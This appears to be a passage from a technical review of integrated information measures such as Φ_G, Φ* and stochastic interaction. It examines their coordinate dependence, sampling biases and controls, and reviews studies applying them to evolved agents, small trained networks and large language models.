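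u(t) = [x₁(t) + x₂(t)] / √2 and v(t) = [x₁(t) − x₂(t)] / √2
u(t+1) = 0.8 u(t) + (e₁ + e₂) / √2
v(t+1) = (e₁ − e₂) / √2

After the rotation, neither coordinate depends on the other's past. Their noise terms are also uncorrelated, because e₁ and e₂ have equal variance. All six practical measures are therefore zero for any correlation between e₁ and e₂, although Φ_G was 0.297 bits on the original axes. The time-delayed mutual information is still 0.737 bits, because a rotation preserves information.

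Unconnected units can just as easily appear coupled. If one unit keeps 80% of its previous value and the other keeps none, recording their scaled sum and difference instead of their individual values gives data that match the original coupled pair, including all its positive scores.

The coordinates u and v are the pair's principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which activity varies most and least. Analysts often reduce a large recording to its principal components. If the data are Gaussian, the parts then share no information at the same moment, so stochastic interaction equals whole-minus-sum. The reduction also leaves the spectral approximation with no correlations to cluster.

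Larger systems have the same problem. The one-way ring of eight units had a Φ* of 2.40 bits, but in coordinates that describe waves around the ring, its activity separates into five groups, two single coordinates and three pairs, that don't influence one another. A split between these groups has a Φ* of zero. Almost any linear network of three or more units has some set of coordinates in which no links cross one of the splits, so searching for the lowest Φ_G over all coordinates as well as all splits would nearly always give zero.

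*Integrated information and dimensionality in continuous attractor dynamics* (2017) proposes an index based on the dimension of the dynamics. This index does not depend on coordinates, but it is much coarser than the usual measures. *Greater than the parts* (2021), a review of information decomposition, defends dependence on coordinates as "not a bug, but rather a feature", because a theory of wholes and parts should give a different answer when the parts change. That is reasonable if the parts are already clear, as with separate machines, but in a trained network much of the problem is choosing the parts.

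The choice of units is especially awkward in transformers. Each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that rotating the axes of this stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, doesn't change the model's outputs. *ARO* (2026) describes the same symmetry in models that use RMSNorm, a common way of rescaling activations. Two models that carry out the same computation could therefore have different values of Φ if each coordinate of the stream counts as a unit.

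Training may still favour some axes. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each unit in one language model with the most similar unit in another and measured their correlation on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. In most of their comparisons, the original axes gave a much lower correlation than the best rotation they could find. This is some reason to start with the original axes, but not to rely on them alone.

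The units can also be learned features, such as those from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a large set of directions, the features, and describes each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. These features may match what the model represents better than single neurons do. But there are often more features than neurons, and most features are inactive most of the time, which makes the statistics harder to estimate.

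### Heads and experts

Attention heads give a manageable number of units, but each head produces a list of numbers, not a single activation. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) reduced each list to its norm, the square root of the sum of its squares. They acknowledge that this leaves out much of the information. For example, a head that switches between two opposite outputs with the same norm would appear constant.

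Rotating the axes does not change a vector's length, but other adjustments that have no effect on the model can. If an engineer doubles one number in a head's output and halves the weights that multiply it in the next step, the model behaves the same, but the pattern of recorded lengths for that head changes. Measuring the length of what the head finally adds to the residual stream avoids this problem.

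Some models contain experts, which are blocks of units that process only the tokens a router sends them. If the router picks two of eight experts at random for each token, any given expert runs 25% of the time, but only 14% of the time when a particular other expert is running, so their activities are correlated even if they never exchange information.

The result also depends on which components are included. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found a gradual change across layers when they scored only the blocks that process each position separately, but a sharper peak in the middle layers when they added attention.

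### What counts as the past

In a recurrent network, the past is the activity of the units at one step, and the future is the activity of the same units at the next step. New input may arrive between steps, but the network applies the same update rule each time.

When a language model generates text, the usual choice is one time step per token. The past is the activity that produced one token, and the future is the activity that produces the next. The past can affect the future in two ways, because the chosen token becomes part of the next input and attention heads can use stored results from earlier positions. A head can influence later layers at the next token through these stored results, but it can influence its own layer or an earlier one only through the choice of token.

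When each time step is one token, much of the model's computation appears in the recording as correlation at the same moment, because early layers influence later ones within a single pass. Suppose that one unit takes the value of a fresh coin flip at each token and a unit in a later layer copies it during the same pass. The time-delayed mutual information is 0 bits, and so is Φ_G, even though the first unit fully determines the second. Stochastic interaction is 1 bit, but it would also be 1 bit if both units had received the coin flip from elsewhere.

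Layers can be treated as time steps, with the activity in one layer as the past, the activity in the next as the future, and many tokens as the samples. But every layer has its own weights, so the analyst has to estimate a separate score for each pair of adjacent layers. In an ordinary feedforward network, the third unit of one layer has no special correspondence to the third unit of the next, so the analyst must also decide which groups of units in the two layers belong to the same part. The residual stream does have matching coordinates, but each layer adds to it and leaves most of the old value in place, so much of the score measures information that the layer merely passed on.

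The number of steps between past and future also changes the result. In the two-unit system, time-delayed mutual information falls from 0.737 bits at one step to 0.38 at two and 0.08 at five. These values are upper limits on Φ* and Φ_G at those lags. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) recommends reporting at least one alternative lag, because the theory does not specify the right one.

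### Texts that drift

The measures assume that a recording's statistics stay constant, but a model may restate the question, do a calculation and then summarize, all in one answer. Average activity can shift between these stages, and pooling them can make unrelated units appear to interact.

Suppose that two unconnected units each have independent noise of variance 1, and the average activity of both rises from −1 to 1 halfway through a long recording. In the pooled data, each unit has a variance of 2. The correlation between the units is 0.5, both at the same moment and one step apart, because either unit's activity partly indicates which half of the recording it came from. The Gaussian formulas then give a Φ_G of 0.19 bits and a stochastic interaction of 0.22 bits, although both should be zero.

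Subtracting the average from each half removes the error here, but real texts rarely change at one known point. Mediano and colleagues point out that, for recordings in general, it is unrealistic to assume constant statistics over a long recording, while a short one may not cover all the states the system would visit. Using many short texts is a reasonable compromise. The analyst can then subtract the average activity across texts at each position, although differences in topic between texts will remain.

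### Shared input

All the units in a language model respond to the same text. If this shared input were unpredictable at each step, it would act like the correlated noise in the two-unit system, and Φ_G would stay at zero for unconnected modules.

But in text, the topic, language and style usually persist from one token to the next. This persistence creates the same false link between modules as the shift in average activity. One module's present state gives information about the topic, which helps predict the other module's next state. Φ_G is then positive even though the modules are not connected, so its resistance to shared noise does not extend to a shared prompt.

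Two modules can predict each other because they communicate or because they respond to the same text. Controlling for the full text cannot separate these causes in a deterministic model, because the text fixes every activation and leaves nothing to predict. An analyst can control for part of the text, such as the current token, but then cannot tell whether the remaining relationship comes from communication or from the rest of the text.

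A programmer can test whether one group of units affects another by running the model on one text, replacing the first group's activations with values from a different text, and checking whether the second group's later activity changes. If it never does, the groups were responding to a common input.

### Randomness in a deterministic network

If one continuous activation exactly determines another, their mutual information is infinite, because knowing the first to more decimal places can keep adding information about the second. This happens in a recurrent network that receives no changing input, and it can happen between successive layers. If the relationship is linear, the prediction error in the Gaussian formula is zero, so the logarithm has no finite value.

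If the relationship is nonlinear, the formula gives a finite value only because it treats whatever a linear prediction misses as noise. The score then depends partly on how nonlinear the units' responses are.

Adding real noise makes the information finite, but the score then depends on how much noise is added. If one unit copies another whose activity has a variance of 1, the copy carries 3.3 bits when the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 6.6 bits when it is 0.01. Noise can also multiply the activations instead of being added to them. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, 2026) describes a proof that one such scheme, continuous dropout, keeps the information between inputs and activations finite in networks that use ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. If the network was trained without this noise, however, the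 score is for an altered network.

Binning, which sorts continuous activations into a limited number of ranges, caused a long dispute over how networks learn. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby sorted the activations of a small tanh network into 30 bins and estimated how much information each layer held about the input. The estimate rose and then fell, and they suggested that this "compression" helps networks perform well on new data. Andrew Saxe and colleagues found no compression when they used ReLU and 100 bins. The two groups then disputed each other's estimates.

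For a tanh network, the true mutual information could not have risen and fallen in this way. It is infinite for continuous inputs, and for a finite dataset it is almost always the logarithm of the number of inputs, because each input produces its own pattern of activations. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that binned values depend more on the estimator and the dataset than on the true mutual information.

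Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided the problem by training quantised networks, in which each activation could take at most 256 values, so they could calculate the information exactly. This differs from binning a recording because the next layer receives the rounded values, so the network itself no longer has the discarded detail. They found compression in the output layer and last hidden layer of the tanh network, but only in the output layer of the ReLU network, so each side had been partly right. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Information Decomposition Reveals the Structure of Neural Representations*, used the same method to study how information spreads across neurons.

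Quantisation makes the information finite, but large layers still have too many possible states to count. In wider networks, Lorenzen and colleagues again found the maximum possible information in nearly every layer. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, calculate that 10,000 samples are enough for only about ten units, even if each unit is just on or off. With more units, the estimate levels off at the logarithm of the number of samples.

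A simple whole-minus-sum estimate is meaningless when no state repeats in the sample. If each half of a network is in a different state in every one of 10,000 samples, each half appears to predict its own future perfectly, giving an estimated log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits of information about that future. The whole network also gets 13.3 bits, so the score is 13.3 − 26.6 = −13.3 bits regardless of how the network is wired.

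### How much data a layer needs

The Gaussian formulas need only covariances, but a layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances at a single moment. The joint covariance matrix for past and present has 8,192 rows, and inverting it requires more than 8,192 independent samples. A 100-token answer provides 99 transitions, so the analyst needs at least 83 such answers, and more in practice because successive tokens are not independent.

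Even when the matrix is invertible, the estimates can be badly wrong. With n units and a much larger number N of independent samples, chance correlations add about 0.72 n²/N bits to the time-delayed mutual information. For 4,096 units of pure noise and 100,000 samples, a fuller calculation gives 126 bits when the true value is zero. Each half of the layer has about a quarter of this error, so subtracting both halves, as whole-minus-sum does, leaves roughly half of it, or about 64 bits of apparent integration among independent units. Reducing this remaining error to 1 bit would take about 6 million samples.

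The same error distorts the search for the weakest split. With 100,000 samples, cutting off one unit adds only about 0.06 bits of false integration, compared with 64 bits for a split into halves. Small samples therefore further bias the search toward isolating a single unit.

Shrinkage is a common way to stabilise the estimate. The analyst multiplies every estimated covariance between different variables by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1, and leaves the variances unchanged. This makes the matrix invertible even with few samples, provided every unit varies, but it weakens real relationships. In the two-unit system with independent noise, a λ of 0.1 lowers the time-delayed mutual information from 0.737 to 0.581 bits and Φ_G from 0.297 to 0.249. Many programs set λ from the data, so it may differ between two networks. Analysts comparing networks should use the same number of samples for each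 and report how the ranking changes with λ.

Coarse-graining reduces the number of variables, for example by averaging groups of units or keeping only the largest principal components. It also limits which divisions the analyst can find, because no split can pass through a group that has become one variable. Recording random subsets of units avoids this restriction, but the unrecorded units may then act as a shared input to the recorded ones. Ehrlich and colleagues prove bounds on the error from coarse-graining for their own measure of neural representations, but the bounds do not apply to Φ.

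The Gaussian assumption can also hide interactions completely. If a unit computes the XOR of two fair coin flips, its covariance with each coin is zero, so the Gaussian formula gives 0 bits of information between the coins and the unit instead of the true 1 bit. Attention multiplies activations together, so interactions that covariances miss could be common in transformers.

Riedl and Rosas suggest copula normalisation for data that are not Gaussian. It replaces each unit's values with their ranks and maps the ranks onto a bell curve. This helps with skewed activations and extreme values, but the XOR would still go undetected because the method does not change how the variables combine. Estimators that make no Gaussian assumption could detect the XOR in small groups of units, but they need far more data as the groups grow.

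### Controls for a credible measurement

An untrained network with the same architecture and inputs shows how much of a score comes from the architecture and the text. Checkpoints saved during training are also useful. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that the pattern they studied was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. But training also changes how strongly and how variably the units respond, so each checkpoint needs its own shuffled comparison.

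A suitable shuffle for Φ pairs one group's activity on one text with the other group's activity on a different text. This preserves each group's own dynamics but breaks the relationship between the groups. Matching the texts by position also preserves any drift common to all answers, so the shuffled score includes the false integration that drift causes. A real score above the shuffled one shows that the groups are related on a given text, but only the intervention can show that they communicate.

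Repeating the calculation with half the data checks for sampling error, which roughly doubles when the sample halves. If a score is 80 bits with all the data and 140 bits with half, the error in the first score is about 60 bits, so the value with unlimited data is probably closer to 20 bits. Riedl and Rosas also recommend testing the whole procedure on simple systems with known answers, including copying and XOR.

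The analyst should then repeat the measurement on the original axes, on principal components and after many random rotations. If the score at the weakest split is much lower on the original axes than after the rotations, the neurons probably line up with real modules. If it is lowest on the principal components, the network may still have modules, but they would not be groups of individual neurons.

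Computing more than one measure is useful only if the measures can disagree. Φ_G and Φ* are a good pair because they respond differently to redundancy. If they rank two networks differently, the analyst should check for redundancy before calling either network modular. The analyst should also report time-delayed mutual information and average correlation as simpler statistics for comparison.

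## Results from small trained and evolved networks

Many of these difficulties don't arise in networks with a dozen units or fewer. An analyst can put such a network into every possible state, or record it for long enough to see most of the states it uses, and then try every way of splitting it. Most of the results come from simulated agents whose networks evolved. In each of thousands of generations, a computer copies the most successful networks with random mutations. Ordinary training instead uses gradient descent, which adjusts every weight in small steps that reduce the error.

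### Agents that need a memory

In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved agents that had to cross a maze of parallel walls with one door in each. Each agent's network had 12 binary units: six sensors, two motors and four internal units. A signal in each doorway showed whether the next door was to the right, but it vanished when the agent left the doorway, so the agent had to remember it. They ran 64 separate evolutions, each with 50,000 generations of 300 agents.

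Their Φ is the stochastic interaction across the weakest normalised split, calculated for the subset of units that scores highest (the main complex). To compare Φ with five simpler measures, they correlated each of the six with fitness across the 64 runs.

| Measure | Rank correlation with fitness |
|---|---|
| Φ of the main complex | 0.937 |
| Stochastic interaction with every unit as a separate part | 0.784 |
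| Same-time dependence among all units | 0.776 |
| Information from sensors to motors one step later | 0.63 |
| Whole-minus-sum with every unit as a separate part | 0.553 |
| Time-delayed mutual information of the whole | 0.335 |

This is some of the best evidence that Φ can provide information that simpler statistics don't. The runs fell into two groups, with fitness either above 70% of the maximum or below about 60%, depending largely on whether the agents had evolved a memory. A division into two groups cannot by itself produce a rank correlation above 0.75, so Φ must also have tracked differences in fitness within the groups.

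It is less clear whether Φ identified the units that mattered. Edlund and colleagues report that the main complex usually contained only sensors and motors, and only occasionally included the memory unit. Yet the memory unit was the hub of the circuit in their fittest network, where disabling the other three internal units had no effect on fitness. Because the motors move the agent and so change what its sensors detect, some of the measured integration may have arisen through the maze instead of the network's connections. Sensors facing the same wall also share input, which stochastic interaction counts as integration.

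*The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, a follow-up to the maze study, found that the minimum integration among agents rose with their fitness. Because this was a minimum, a network could have more integration than its fitness required.

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, avoided the problem of the environment by calculating exact Φ (version 3.0) from each network's full transition table. Their agents had two sensors, two motors and four hidden units, and had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. The networks had no feedback to the sensors or from the motors, so only the hidden units could form a complex. They ran evolution 50 times on each of four tasks, for 60,000 generations per run.

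| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final fitness | Average correlation of Φ with fitness within a run | Runs ending with perfect fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 0.11 | 13 (7 with Φ = 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 0.21 | 22 (6 with Φ = 0) |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0.27 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0.50 | 0 |

Task 4 requires more memory than task 1. In task 1, a block that covers both sensors is always the larger one, so the agent needs memory only to work out which way the block is moving. In task 4, the agent has to combine information from at least three time steps to tell the sizes apart. Φ ended significantly higher in task 4 than in task 1, although the agents performed worse. Every run that exceeded 90% fitness in task 4 had an integrated complex, and the best network without one reached 89.8%.

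The researchers also made task 1 harder by disabling one sensor, so that agents had to use memory to judge a block's size, and Φ rose significantly. Φ also rose in separate runs with one motor disabled. These comparisons are more convincing than the ones between tasks because the blocks and the rules stayed the same. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* later reported a similar effect of social demands, with lower Φ in agents whose fitness had not depended on interacting with others.

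Task 1 had two kinds of perfect solution, which is the most informative result for a test of modularity. In one run, the network became integrated early, then lost its integration at about generation 13,800, and its fitness jumped. It ended with two hidden units that each fed back only to themselves. In another run, two-way connections between hidden units appeared shortly before fitness rose from 87.5% to 100%. Φ distinguished these networks, which the agents' scores alone could not do.

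However, Albantakis and colleagues call the first kind of network modular because its Φ is zero, so their study can't show that Φ detects modules. An independent test would have to identify the modules another way, such as by damaging parts of the network.

Their explanation for the rise in Φ also depends on the networks being small. With only four hidden units, a network that reuses its units in combination can carry out more functions than one that keeps them separate. The researchers note that a network with Φ = 0 could solve any of the tasks if it had enough units and time steps. A large trained network has far more units, so there is less reason to expect harder tasks to make it more integrated.

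### Vehicles that lose integration

Pae and Krichmar (2025), in *Integrated Information in Genetically Evolved Braitenberg Vehicles*, found the opposite trend. They evolved four types of simulated robot that steer towards or away from a light, as in thought experiments by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. Each robot had two inputs, two outputs and four hidden tanh units, all connected to one another. The researchers ran evolution five times for each type, for 1,000 generations per run, and measured Φ (version 3.0) in the hidden units of the best 25 robots at five points in each run. Average Φ fell in all four types as the robots became more accurate.

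Some of the difference may come from the starting networks. The block-catching agents began with no connections, so their Φ started at zero and could only rise. The vehicles began with random weights on every connection among the hidden units, so their Φ could fall substantially.

The vehicles also had no need for memory. Their fitness depended on how closely they followed the path of an ideal vehicle, whose wheel speeds depend only on the light reaching its sensors at that moment. This task doesn't require two-way connections among the hidden units, so evolution could weaken them without making the vehicles less accurate. The one-sensor experiment supports this explanation because it shows that a greater need for memory can raise Φ.

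The third possible cause is the measurement. Pae and Krichmar recorded 1,000 time steps, counted a unit as on when its activity was above its median, and built the transition table from the changes they observed. If a well-practised robot repeats the same few movements, more of the 16 possible states will be missing from its table, and Φ could change even if the hidden units influence each other as strongly as before. This method also counts changes that come from the light sensors as caused by the hidden units.

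The researchers suggest that early networks were exploring and later ones had settled into something like a habit, which they compare with learning in rats. The experiment does not distinguish this idea from the simpler explanations. Φ also did not fall in every case. It stayed high mainly in one run of one vehicle type, and two late robots that both steered towards the light had Φ values of 1.45 and 0. The results are probably less statistically significant than reported, because the 25 robots from each generation were related and there were only five independent runs per type.

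An experiment could separate these causes by starting some vehicles with connections and others without, giving half of them a task that requires memory, and calculating every transition table from imposed states. Until then, we can infer little about a network from a rise or fall in Φ during training unless we know its starting point and what its task required.

### A score for feedforward layers

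Exact Φ is zero for any feedforward network. *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory* (Marrow, Michaud and Hoel, 2020) avoided this by measuring how one layer affects the next, without requiring the later layer to affect the earlier one.

They replace the first layer's activations with random noise, drawing each unit's value independently and uniformly from its whole range. They then sort the activations of both layers into bins and calculate the mutual information between the layers' joint states, which they call effective information. Any dependence between the layers must come from the connections, because the noise has no structure of its own.

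The next step is to calculate the mutual information between each sending unit and each receiving unit, under the same noise, and add up the results. Feedforward integrated information is the joint value minus this sum. A few layers of binary units, with fair coin flips as the noise, illustrate what it measures.

| What the receiving units compute | Joint information (bits) | Sum over pairs (bits) | Feedforward integration (bits) |
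|---|---|---|---|
| A XOR B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A copy of A, and a copy of B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Two copies of A | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| A XOR B, and C XOR D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A XOR B XOR C, and B XOR C XOR D | 2 | 0 | 2 |

XOR correctly gets a positive score, although it has no feedback. The researchers interpret a negative score as a sign that the joint effects are mostly noisy. But the third layer has no noisy joint effects, and its score is negative because the sum counts the same bit twice.

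The last two layers show a more serious problem with using this score to find modules. The fourth consists of two separate circuits and the fifth can't be divided, yet both score 2 bits, because the score adds up joint effects wherever they occur. Searching for the weakest split would distinguish the layers, since dividing the fourth into its two circuits loses nothing, while every way of dividing the fifth loses at least 1 bit.

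Marrow and colleagues measured these quantities during training in two sets of very small networks. One set classified iris flowers from four measurements, with layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units. The other classified handwritten digits, with layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 units. To keep these networks small, the researchers shrank the images to 5 × 5 pixels and used only the digits 0 to 4. They trained three networks for each task.

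Effective information changed most when the networks' error was falling fastest. It stayed roughly flat later, when the networks were only fitting peculiarities of their training examples. In many hidden and output layers, effective information first rose because individual connections became better at transmitting the noise. It then fell because the connections' effects overlapped more, which made it harder to tell which input had caused a change.

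The digit networks also developed more feedforward integration than the flower networks. Marrow and colleagues attribute this to the harder task, but the two sets of networks also differed in shape, and a layer with 25 inputs allows more joint effects than one with 4. Training networks of the same shape on both tasks would be a fairer comparison.

Sampling may also have inflated the digit networks' scores. The supplement to a preprint of the same work shows that with 8 bins per unit, estimates of effective information settle within 10 million samples only for layers up to 6 units wide. The digit network's 25 inputs have about 4 × 10²² possible joint states at that bin count, so hardly any would occur twice in 10 million samples, which makes the estimate too high.

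### Exact Φ against simpler measures in learning agents

Langer and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure matters in agents that learn. Their agents are based on active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as ways of reducing "free energy", which in this experiment is the agent's average surprise at its sensor readings. Each agent predicts those readings with an internal model made of two, three or four binary units. The researchers trained 1,000 agents of each size for 50,000 steps and analysed the second half of training.

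Their simplest measure of integration, Φ_T, treats every unit as a separate part. For each unit, it measures how much information the other units' present states give about that unit's next state, once the unit's own present state and the agent's action are known. Φ_T is the sum of these amounts. The researchers also calculated multi-information, which measures the total statistical dependence among the model's observations, internal states and actions and involves no cuts.

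In the four-unit agents, Φ_T and multi-information were high when free energy was low, and the rank correlations were strong. Φ from version 3.0 showed a similar but weaker trend. The exact measures' correlations with the agent's surprise at individual moments were between 0 and about −0.3 for Φ in version 3.0, between 0 and −0.2 for Φ in version 4.0, and around 0 for φs.

Langer and colleagues conclude that Φ_T and multi-information come much closer to measuring information flow in the network. This is plausible for Φ_T, which by definition measures influence between units, but the experiment did not measure information flow separately, so the conclusion rests on correlations with free energy. Multi-information has an advantage in that comparison because it includes the observations the agent is trying to predict, whereas the exact measures cover only the internal units.

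How well an agent predicted, as measured by free energy, was also almost unrelated to how well it avoided walls (rank correlation between −0.07 and 0.02). Some agents had very low free energy because they were stuck against a wall, where little changes. A measure that tracks free energy may therefore be a poor indicator of how well a network does its task. None of these correlations shows whether the network contains modules.

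### Recurrent networks trained by gradient descent

No published study appears to have calculated Φ*, Φ_G or stochastic interaction for recurrent networks trained by gradient descent. No study appears to have tested whether a version of Φ can recover modules that experimenters built into a trained network or encouraged during training, either. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because these are the small networks most similar to the systems the score is meant for.

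Two studies come close to measuring Φ in trained networks. *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* (2021) trained 20 recurrent networks on an extended version of XOR, five at each of four difficulty levels. It decomposed the information that hidden units carry about the output and identified individual units with specialised roles, which were not apparent from the overall pattern of activity. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* found that synergy increased as networks learned several tasks, and that performance depended critically on the synergistic units in tasks that required combining sources. Neither study measured integration across a network's weakest split.

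*Comparing Information-Theoretic Measures of Complexity in Boltzmann Machines* (Kanwal, Grochow and Ay, 2017) tracked total information flow, a measure of the whole network, in Hopfield networks as they learned. These networks store patterns by strengthening connections between units that are active together. Total information flow tended to rise as the network was trained on more patterns. The result has little bearing on modules because the learning rule is not gradient descent and every unit connects to every other.

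In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find the units that carried the answer, the researchers replaced the activity of chosen units with activity from a different sequence and checked whether the output changed to match that sequence. The smallest set of units that changed the output this way at least 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Equally accurate networks can therefore spread the same information over different numbers of units. The paper does not report φs for these networks, but they are small enough that someone could calculate it after dividing the activations into a few levels.

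He and colleagues calculated φs for untrained networks of four and five units. In one network, an arbitrarily small drop in the reliability of a single unit lowered φs from 1.13 to 0.33 bits. The value jumps because the selected split changes, as in the pair of units that copy each other. They found 849 such jumps when they scanned the settings around 400 random networks, and they proved that a jump can occur without exact symmetry. A sudden change in φs between two checkpoints during training might therefore reflect a tiny change in the weights. The loss per connection does not jump when the selected split changes, so it would be sensible to report it alongside φs.

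The closest attempt to encourage modules is *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025). It trained recurrent networks on a task while reducing the mutual information between chosen groups of units, using a second network to estimate it. An analyst could check whether the weakest split of Φ_G falls between those groups. But training already reduces a closely related statistic, so finding the split there would be weaker evidence than recovering modules that arose from the wiring or the task.

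The two-group networks of Béna and Goodman would provide a better test, because the experimenters controlled the wiring and measured specialisation separately. Running times reported by Kitazono and colleagues suggest that computing Φ_G with Queyranne's algorithm would take about two hours per network for the later version, which has 50 units in all. If Φ_G falls steadily as the experimenters remove cross-connections, it is tracking the wiring. If it drops only when almost none are left, which is when the groups began to specialise, it is a much better guide to function.

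## Measurements on large language models

Language models have too many units for the exhaustive calculations that work on a network of a dozen units. Researchers have therefore either compressed a model's activations into a few binary variables and computed exact Φ from those, or kept all its attention heads and measured them in pairs.

### Exact Φ from four components

*Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?* (Li, 2025) used people's scored answers from an earlier study of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. The questions tested whether people could take a hint, allow for someone's false belief, explain behaviour in a story or recognise irony. Li reasoned from the theory of consciousness behind Φ that, if the model's activations reflect the understanding behind an answer, Φ should be higher for good answers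 than for poor ones.

Four open models read the answers but did not write any: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The procedure had six steps:

1. Feed the question and the answer to a model, and record one layer's activations for each token. These are vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 8,192 in the largest model.
2. Replace each answer token's vector with a weighted average of the question's vectors, giving the most weight to the question tokens that resemble it most.
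3. Join answers with the same score into one long series. The original answers were short, so Li had three chatbots paraphrase them until each group had at least 1,000 words.
4. Draw random selections of about 50 to 1,000 tokens from these answers. Reduce each selection to four principal components, and count a component as on when it is above its own mean.
5. Keep the selection that best fits the theory's assumptions: that the next state depends only on the present one, and that the components update independently given that state.
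6. Count how often each of the 16 possible states follows each of the others, and compute exact Φ from that table with PyPhi. Average the result over the states, weighted by how often each occurs.

Li repeated this analysis for 13 layers per model, versions 3.0 and 4.0 of integrated information theory, and several ways of weighting the question's words. Each analysis also included 10 random orders of the answers and 10 random orders of the vector's dimensions. The analyses produced 165,365 valid samples in total.

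Li used three criteria for success. Better answers had to have a higher average Φ on more than 80% of the questions in a task. The difference in Φ between scores had to be statistically significant. Φ also had to predict the scores better than a "span representation", a plain description of the text made from its first vector, its last vector, their product and their difference. Li calculated each of these four parts from the same four components used for Φ, so the span representation had 16 numbers.

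In the last layer, no combination of model and task met the first criterion. Across all 13 layers, four cases met the first two criteria, all in the deeper layers of the smaller Llama model, but none met the third. The span representation predicted scores better than Φ in nearly every comparison. Its use of 16 numbers doesn't explain this advantage, because Li also tested 16-number breakdowns of Φ, and they usually predicted scores less well than the span representation too.

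Even the four partial successes are about as many as chance would produce. If a coin toss decided which answers had the higher Φ, the chance of passing the 80% mark would be about 1.1% for Li's 13 usable questions about hints, 0.2% for the 19 about false beliefs and 1.9% for the 12 about irony. Over four models, 13 layers and two versions of Φ, that makes about three chance passes in these tasks, which is the number Li found. The fourth partial success was in the story task.

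After the dimensions were shuffled, two cases met all three criteria, both in the last layer of Mixtral, and the span representation lost its consistent lead. Li treats this as a tentative sign that deserves attention, but the two cases are not evidence about Mixtral, however the shuffling was done. If every vector got the same shuffle, the principal components could change only in sign, because they don't depend on the order of the dimensions. A sign change swaps "on" and "off" and leaves Φ the same, so any new result must come from the random selection of answers. If different answers got different shuffles, the joined series would mix unrelated dimensions.

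### What four on–off components leave out

Each component is a weighted mix of all 4,096 dimensions, so a cut between components does not separate one group of units from another. Two real modules may contribute to the same component, and a module whose activity varies little may not appear in any of them. The components are also chosen to be uncorrelated at any one moment, which can erase integration between the original units. Four components can be divided into two groups in only seven ways, compared with roughly 10¹²³³ for 4,096 units.

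Small samples can also distort Φ. The table contains 64 probabilities, one for each component in each state, but a series of 50 tokens visits each state only about three times on average. If a component happens to switch on all three times, it appears deterministic, which can raise Φ. The series for good and poor answers also differ in length, so part of any difference in Φ could come from the amount of text. Checking the theory's assumptions doesn't solve this, since a short series may pass because it has too little data to reveal a violation.

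Step 2 makes the results still harder to interpret. Li analysed averages of the model's activations for the question, combined by Li's own formula, so how one state leads to the next depends on that formula and the wording of the answer as well as on the model. Φ can be positive here, although it must be zero for a single forward pass, because the calculation uses a table of which state tends to follow which and treats those regularities as if the components caused them.

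Li's mostly negative result is evidence that this version of Φ adds little to a simple description of the same data, at least for predicting how well someone answered a question. It is not evidence for or against modules in these models.

### Training with part of the formula

In *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) adapted Li's procedure to reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward. They first added Φ to the reward, but they could not compute it reliably for more than three components, and adding it brought no clear benefit.

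They then kept only the first step of the calculation, intrinsic information. In the earlier two-unit example, this was the 1.19 ibits that the present state specified about the future before any cut. Intrinsic information is high when the present state strongly predicts both the next state and the previous one. Computing it requires no search through splits.

The researchers combined this reward with one for correct answers and used both to train a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. On a test of difficult science questions, the version with four components cut the average answer length by 31%, from 5,753 tokens to 3,988. Accuracy rose from 17% to 23%, but training with only the reward for correct answers raised it to 40%.

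The reward that takes less compute omits the part of Φ that measures unity. Two unconnected binary units that each keep their value have 2 ibits of intrinsic information, although their φs is 0. A model could therefore receive a high reward even if its components work separately.

### Decomposing what two heads carry forward

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treated attention heads as units and used integrated information decomposition, or ΦID. This method classifies the time-delayed mutual information between two units by the form it takes at the start and end of a time step. At each point, the information can be redundant, unique to the first unit, unique to the second or synergistic, which gives 16 combinations, called atoms.

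In the earlier example of an XOR unit paired with a coin-flip unit, one bit changes from synergistic to unique, because at first it can be read only from both units together and afterward it can be read only from the XOR unit. If both units hold the same bit and keep it, the bit is redundant before and after.

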